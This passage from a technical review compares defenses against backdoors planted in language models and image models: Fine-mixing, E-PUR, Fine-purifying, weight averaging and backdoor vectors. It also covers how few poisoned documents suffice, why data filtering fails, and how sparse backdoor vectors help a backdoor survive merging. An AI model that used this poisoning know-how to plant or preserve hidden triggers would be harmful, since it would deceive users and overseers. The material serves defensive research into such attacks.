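| Advertisement | Mistral-7B | 90.6% | 28.6% |
| Advertisement | Llama3-8B | 50.2% | 30.8% |
| Phishing | Qwen2-7B | 71.0% | 96.2% |
| Phishing | Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 5.8% |
| Phishing | Llama3-8B | 0% | 25.8% |

The 71.0% rate for phishing on Qwen2-7B is therefore no evidence that the backdoor survived. The advertisement results for Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B are much stronger evidence, because the rates are far higher with the trigger than without it. Chen and colleagues do not report a proper baseline, which would be a clean model put through the same mixing and fine-tuning.

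It is also unclear how closely Chen and colleagues followed the original method. They describe keeping the weights that are most similar to the clean model's, whereas random mixing ignores similarity and selective mixing keeps the weights that differ most. The confusion may come from the 2022 paper, where one sentence describes selective mixing as a way to "reserve" the least-changed weights and also set them back to their pre-trained values. Chen and colleagues don't give the reserve ratio, the amount of clean data or the accuracy of the repaired models, so there is no way to tell how strong a repair they attempted.

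In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) planted a simpler backdoor, in which a rare string triggered a fixed reply, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions. They moved every weight 10% to 70% of the way back to its original value, then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 clean examples. The attack success rate was zero at every setting. This method resembles the "soft" version of mixing more than random mixing, and they don't mention E-PUR.

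Mixing may have contributed little to this. Without mixing, the same fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in seven of eight separately backdoored copies of the model, and to 9% in the eighth. Fine-tuning alone was much less effective at half the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In three runs on one of the copies, it left attack success rates between 14% and 64%.

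The effect on accuracy varied widely between runs. Xu and colleagues repeated the 50% setting with three different random samples of clean data and measured scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The backdoored model lost 8.6 points in one run and gained about half a point in each of the other two. They also repaired a model trained the same way but without the poisoned data, and it lost 4.5, 3.7 and 0.6 points. Since the average loss was similar without a backdoor, most of it seems to come from the repair procedure. With this much variation, a single run is a poor estimate of how much accuracy is lost to Fine-mixing at this scale. The 2022 results for BERT include only one figure per attack, with no indication of how much it would vary.

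### Why the two studies may disagree

The most likely explanation is that the backdoors differed in how deeply training had built them into the model. Chen and colleagues started from pre-trained models and taught them to follow instructions and to obey the trigger in the same training run. Such from-scratch attacks were usually harder to remove from BERT as well. Mixing such a model with its base also removes some of its ability to follow instructions, which limits how much the defender can mix. Xu and colleagues instead added their backdoor to a finished model in 150 training steps. In a separate test on Qwen, they reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 10% by undoing just 5% of the poisoning update, with no fine-tuning and no loss on MMLU. By contrast, removing BERT's backdoors usually meant resetting well over half of the weights.

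The two backdoors also responded differently to ordinary training. Chen and colleagues tried two defenses that train the model further to ignore injected instructions, using about 20,000 examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of model, test and defense, the backdoor still worked more than 96% of the time. Their learning rate was one eighth of the rate Xu and colleagues used, so smaller changes to the weights could explain some of the difference.

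Such details can matter a great deal in image classifiers. Xu and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning defense to two sets of models with the same type of backdoor, using the same amount of clean data. Attack success after the defense averaged 1.5% in one set and 36.9% in the other. The sets differed mainly in how long and at what learning rate the attacker had trained the models. A defense that works on one backdoored model may therefore fail on a similar one. Neither of the language-model studies establishes how Fine-mixing performs on large models in general.

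### If the base model is poisoned

Mixing does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the pre-trained weights. If fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor, mixing could even strengthen it again. E-PUR would also miss it because a trigger embedding that is equally poisoned in both models shows no suspicious change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their 2023 method. The defender would have to rely on the final fine-tuning, which hardly affected the backdoors in BERT when used alone.

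Recent evidence makes it harder to assume that a base model is clean. Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Xu and colleagues provide some independent support from experiments with Pythia-410M, a small open language model. Their attack success rates were 60% to 79% with 50 poisoned documents and 100% with 250, and using up to 5,000 brought no further gain.

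Xu and colleagues also point out that data filtering would help little against an attacker who can easily produce documents. If a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents, the attacker needs to submit 2,500 to get 250 through. If it catches 99%, the attacker needs 25,000. The publisher can't easily supply an earlier, clean version of the weights either. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the training data, the first will appear on average after about 0.4% of training, so going back to a clean version means repeating almost all of the training.

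Defenders may not need the exact weights that the attacker started from. In the 2023 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues replaced the original weights with versions of BERT and RoBERTa adapted to financial and legal text. Random mixing worked about as well on BERT, where attack success was 43.7% with the adapted weights and 45.9% with the original ones, but less well on RoBERTa, where it rose from 27.0% to 39.5%. Using adapted weights could help a defender who doesn't know which version the attacker used. It would protect less well against a poisoned base model, because adapted versions like these usually start from the official weights and could inherit the same backdoor.

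## Where in the weights does a backdoor sit?

A backdoor could be concentrated in a small set of weights, which a defender might find and reset without changing the rest of the model. It could also be spread over millions of weights that the real task uses too, so that any repair would reduce accuracy somewhat. Random mixing works even if the defender doesn't know which is true, but experiments with it and with later methods give some evidence.

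### When the location is known

In embedding poisoning, the backdoor sits entirely in the trigger word's embedding, because the attacker changes nothing else. On SST-2, neither random nor selective mixing removed this backdoor without E-PUR. With random mixing, the search stopped at ρ = 0.4, so about 307 of the embedding's 768 numbers kept their altered values, enough to set off the backdoor on many inputs. On IMDB, the search with E-PUR stopped at ρ = 0.7, yet the attack success rate was only 7.3%. Keeping 70% of the suspect model's other weights did no harm because the attacker had not changed them.

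When the trigger was an ordinary word, by contrast, the attack still succeeded every time after Zhang and colleagues added E-PUR to fine-pruning, although E-PUR had almost certainly reset the trigger's embedding. This backdoor therefore did not need an altered embedding. Training on poisoned text had made the rest of the network respond to the trigger's original BERT embedding.

Embedding surgery is harder to interpret. Its attack success rate was 100% after fine-pruning alone and 9.2% after fine-pruning with E-PUR, which suggests that the backdoor was in the embedding. But selective mixing without E-PUR lowered the rate to 5.0%, even though its rule should have kept the heavily edited embedding. This backdoor probably needed both the edited embedding and changes elsewhere in the network, so undoing either one disabled it. Either result alone would have suggested the wrong location, because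 resetting weights can remove a fragile behavior even if those weights didn't store it.

### What random resetting can reveal

For the ordinary trigger word on SST-2, random mixing works at ρ between 0.05 and 0.3, which means resetting 70% to 95% of the non-embedding weights. This result is consistent with both a concentrated backdoor and a spread-out one. If the backdoor needs ten particular weights intact, a random mask at ρ = 0.3 keeps all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If a million weights each contribute a little, the mask keeps very nearly 30% of their combined effect, which may be too weak to change the model's answer. The result is evidence against a backdoor with many independent copies, because if any one of ten weights were enough, at least one would survive 97% of the time at ρ = 0.3.

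The recovery of accuracy doesn't show that the task and the backdoor used different weights, because fine-tuning on clean examples retrains only the task.

Repeating the repair with different random masks would be more informative. If a backdoor depended equally on five weights, the share of it that survived at ρ = 0.3 would vary from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This falls to 1.7 points with 768 weights and 0.05 with a million. So if a backdoor depends on more than a few hundred weights, random mixing has much the same effect as scaling the whole change down to 30%. The "soft" version does exactly this scaling, and its results are nearly equal to those of random mixing. This is mild evidence against backdoors that depend on a handful of weights, but it doesn't show whether they depend on hundreds or millions.

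For selective mixing, both ends of the working range (0.01 to 0.05) are five or six times lower, and the best value is near 0.02 instead of 0.2. The most-changed weights therefore contain more task knowledge than a random sample, since fewer are needed for good accuracy, but they also contain more of the backdoor, by roughly the same factor. Zhang and colleagues tried only a few values in this range, so these factors are approximate, but they still suggest that the size of a weight's change is a poor indicator of whether it serves the task or the backdoor.

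### Maps of accuracy and attack success

Zhang and colleagues also mapped the weights between the original BERT and a backdoored classifier. Each map is a flat slice through the space of all possible weights, so every point on it is a complete model. Colors show clean accuracy and contour lines show attack success.

In an easy case, the trigger word on SST-2, there is a region between the two models where accuracy is high and attack success is low. Mixing moves the suspect model towards BERT and into this region. Most of the attacks they mapped look like this. In a hard case, the from-scratch trigger sentence on QNLI, attack success is high throughout the high-accuracy region around the backdoored model. With 64 clean examples it stayed above 70% whatever the value of ρ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the clean and backdoored models lie in different high-accuracy regions, so moving away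 from the backdoor means losing the task first. (Their text gives this case an attack success rate of 88.71%, which is their figure for QQP, not QNLI.)

The maps show only a two-dimensional slice of the model's 110 million dimensions, so there may be a good region just outside it. With 512 clean examples, random mixing reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack on QNLI to 21.9%, so a usable model with a much weaker backdoor could be found. The high attack success at low ρ may also be partly an artifact. BERT fine-tuned on 64 QNLI examples is no better than chance, and a classifier that gives most inputs the target label will appear to have a strong backdoor even if it has none.

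Similar maps in the 2023 follow-up show that the high-accuracy regions are narrower for sentence-pair tasks than for single-text tasks. A repair therefore can't move the weights as far on sentence-pair tasks before accuracy drops, which may help explain why Fine-mixing does worse on them.

### Fine-purifying

The follow-up proposes a method called Fine-purifying, which tries to find the poisoned weights instead of resetting weights at random. It assumes that the weights divide into clean ones, which mainly serve the task, and poisoned ones, which mainly serve the backdoor. The defender proceeds as follows:

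1. For each weight, compute δ, the difference between its suspect and pre-trained values.
2. Estimate H, the curvature of the loss on clean data, which measures how sharply the loss bends as that weight changes. Zhang and colleagues approximate it by the average squared gradient on the clean examples, measured at several points between the suspect and the original model.
3. Compute the score r = δ²/H.
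4. Convert r into p, the probability that the weight is clean.
5. Set the weight to its pre-trained value plus p·δ, then fine-tune the whole model on the clean examples.

The score comes from a model of training as diffusion, in which the random choice of examples randomly perturbs the weights. In this model, the expected value of δ² is proportional to the curvature on the attacker's training data, but the defender can measure curvature only on clean data. The two curvatures should be roughly proportional for a weight that serves the task. If a weight serves the backdoor, the poisoned examples add curvature that is absent on the clean data, so the weight has moved further than the defender would expect and r is large.

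To get p, the defender provisionally treats the fraction ρ of weights with the lowest scores as clean and the rest as poisoned. Let k_c and k_p be the average scores in the two groups. The theory predicts that each group's scores follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with many small values and a long tail. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a weight with score r is clean:

odds = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] · √(k_p / k_c) · exp[−(r/2)(1/k_c − 1/k_p)]

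and p = odds / (1 + odds). For example, take ρ = 0.5, k_c = 1 and k_p = 100. A weight with r = 1 keeps 86% of its change, while one with r = 10 keeps only about 7%.

Zhang and colleagues compared this score with simpler rules. They measured attack success on ordinary trigger words and trigger sentences, averaged over four datasets and two models. They also tested the rules on embedding poisoning, where they knew which weights the attacker had changed, and counted how many of those weights each rule ranked in the top 1%.

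| Rule | Poisoned embedding weights in top 1% | Attack success, ordinary poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| δ²/H (Fine-purifying) | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| δ² alone | 95.4% | 38.1% |
| 1/H alone | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Random mixing | 1.0% | 36.5% |
| "Soft" mixing | 1.0% | 35.9% |

Ranking weights by δ² alone finds nearly all those altered by embedding poisoning, but it does no better than random selection against ordinary poisoning. A method that locates one kind of backdoor therefore may not locate others.

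The same caution applies to the 98.7% for Fine-purifying, because embedding poisoning is an unusually easy test for its score. The trigger is almost certainly absent from the few clean examples, so the gradient for its embedding is zero and the estimated H is close to zero. Any movement in the embedding therefore produces a very large r. Thousands of harmless words are also absent from the clean examples, so a low H alone doesn't identify the trigger, but few of their embeddings will have moved as far.

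The lower attack success on ordinary poisoning is better evidence that the task and the backdoor are partly separable. Most of the gain was on trigger sentences, where Fine-purifying reduced average attack success from 44.0% to 22.5% and did better than random mixing on every dataset and model. For trigger words, the average fell only from 28.9% to 24.7%, and Fine-purifying did worse in three of eight cases. Backdoors that the attacker had limited to a few weights with neural network surgery were no easier to remove, and their attack success was 27.0% after Fine-purifying.

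Replacing the original base model with a version adapted to financial or legal text affected Fine-purifying much as it affected random mixing. Attack success changed from 28.8% to 26.5% on BERT and from 18.4% to 27.0% on RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues explain that the change from the original model to the adapted one is almost at right angles to the changes made by clean or poisoned fine-tuning, so the substitution barely affects the part of δ that matters. However, two unrelated changes to 110 million weights will nearly always be almost at right angles, so this doesn't show that domain knowledge and backdoors occupy special places in the model.

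### Diluting a backdoor by averaging

If the effect of a repair depends on how much of the attacker's change remains, a defender could also dilute the change with other people's models. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, averaged the weights of a backdoored BERT with those of other classifiers fine-tuned from the same base. This needs no clean data and no further training. On SST-2, they tried averaging with one clean model, and then with a clean model and four others that had different backdoors:

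| Trigger | No defense | Average of two models | Average of six models | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonym substitutions | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words associated with the label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Averaging two models keeps half of the attacker's change, which is well above the range where random mixing works on SST-2. Averaging six keeps a sixth, which is within that range. Averaging loses almost no accuracy, because the other models can also do the task. The six-model average scored 93.0% on clean text, slightly better than the backdoored models.

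Arora and colleagues attribute the effect to each backdoor becoming a minority among the merged models. But the backdoor's share can't be the whole explanation. Averaging the rare-word model in equal parts with a clean IMDB model left attack success at 99.5%, while doing the same with a clean Amazon model left it at 78.0%. Averaging it with clean IMDB, Yelp and Amazon models together reduced attack success to 13.1%.

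Attack success also depended on training time. It was 67.3% when the backdoored model had trained for nine epochs (passes through the data) and the clean one for three, well above the results for the other combinations. Longer training probably moves the weights further from BERT's, so half of the backdoored model's change outweighs half of the clean model's.

In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Sun and colleagues show that merging models does not always dilute a backdoor. They fine-tuned one model on clean examples of an emotion-recognition task and another only on backdoor examples. The merged model kept both behaviors, with 92% accuracy and 83% attack success. When they instead merged a clean model with one that had learned the task and the backdoor together, attack success fell from 72% to 8%. The outcome seems to depend on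 how the attacker trained the backdoor as well as on how much of the weight change remains after merging.

### Backdoors as directions

Averaging and mixing both suggest describing a backdoor as a direction in the space of weights, with no need to sort individual weights into clean and poisoned. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define a backdoor vector as

backdoor vector = backdoored fine-tuned weights − clean fine-tuned weights

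where both models have learned the same task. Fine-mixing measures changes from the pre-trained model, which include everything the attacker's model learned about the task. Subtracting a clean fine-tuned model should remove most of that, though a defender who had such a model would have little need for a repair.

In their main experiment, they multiplied the backdoor vector by a number λ and added it to the clean model, so λ = 0 gives the clean model and λ = 1 gives the backdoored one. Between these values, attack success rose steeply while accuracy stayed almost constant. This is stronger evidence than removing a backdoor, because adding the vector creates the backdoor in a model that didn't have one. It shows that the whole vector is enough to produce the backdoor, but not which of its entries matter.

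Pawlak and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but did not test language models. In CLIP, the backdoor vectors were about as spread out as the changes that ordinary tasks produce. On a scale from 0, where every weight changes equally, to 1, where only one weight changes, both scored about 0.33. A change confined to 1% of the weights and spread evenly over them would score 0.9. Some of the spread may be noise, since two separately trained models differ in many ways unrelated to a backdoor.

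To filter out such noise, they subtracted several clean models from the same backdoored one and kept only the weights where every difference had the same sign. An attacker could use the result to make a backdoor that survives merging. They merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, using a trigger that the attacker had optimized against the base model. On the image dataset CIFAR100, this sparse version raised attack success from 27% to 97%, compared with 36% when they kept the same number of weights at random. Some weights therefore matter much more than others, even though the full vector is spread widely. But the selected weights may have changed more than the rest, so the experiment doesn't establish that sign agreement is what identifies them.

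The optimized triggers also complicate any attempt to locate a backdoor in the attacker's changes, because they exploit weaknesses that the public base model already has. Pawlak and colleagues found that these triggers still worked when every merged model was clean, while a fixed patch chosen without reference to the base model had no effect. If language models have similar weaknesses, resetting weights to their pre-trained values would not remove those weaknesses.
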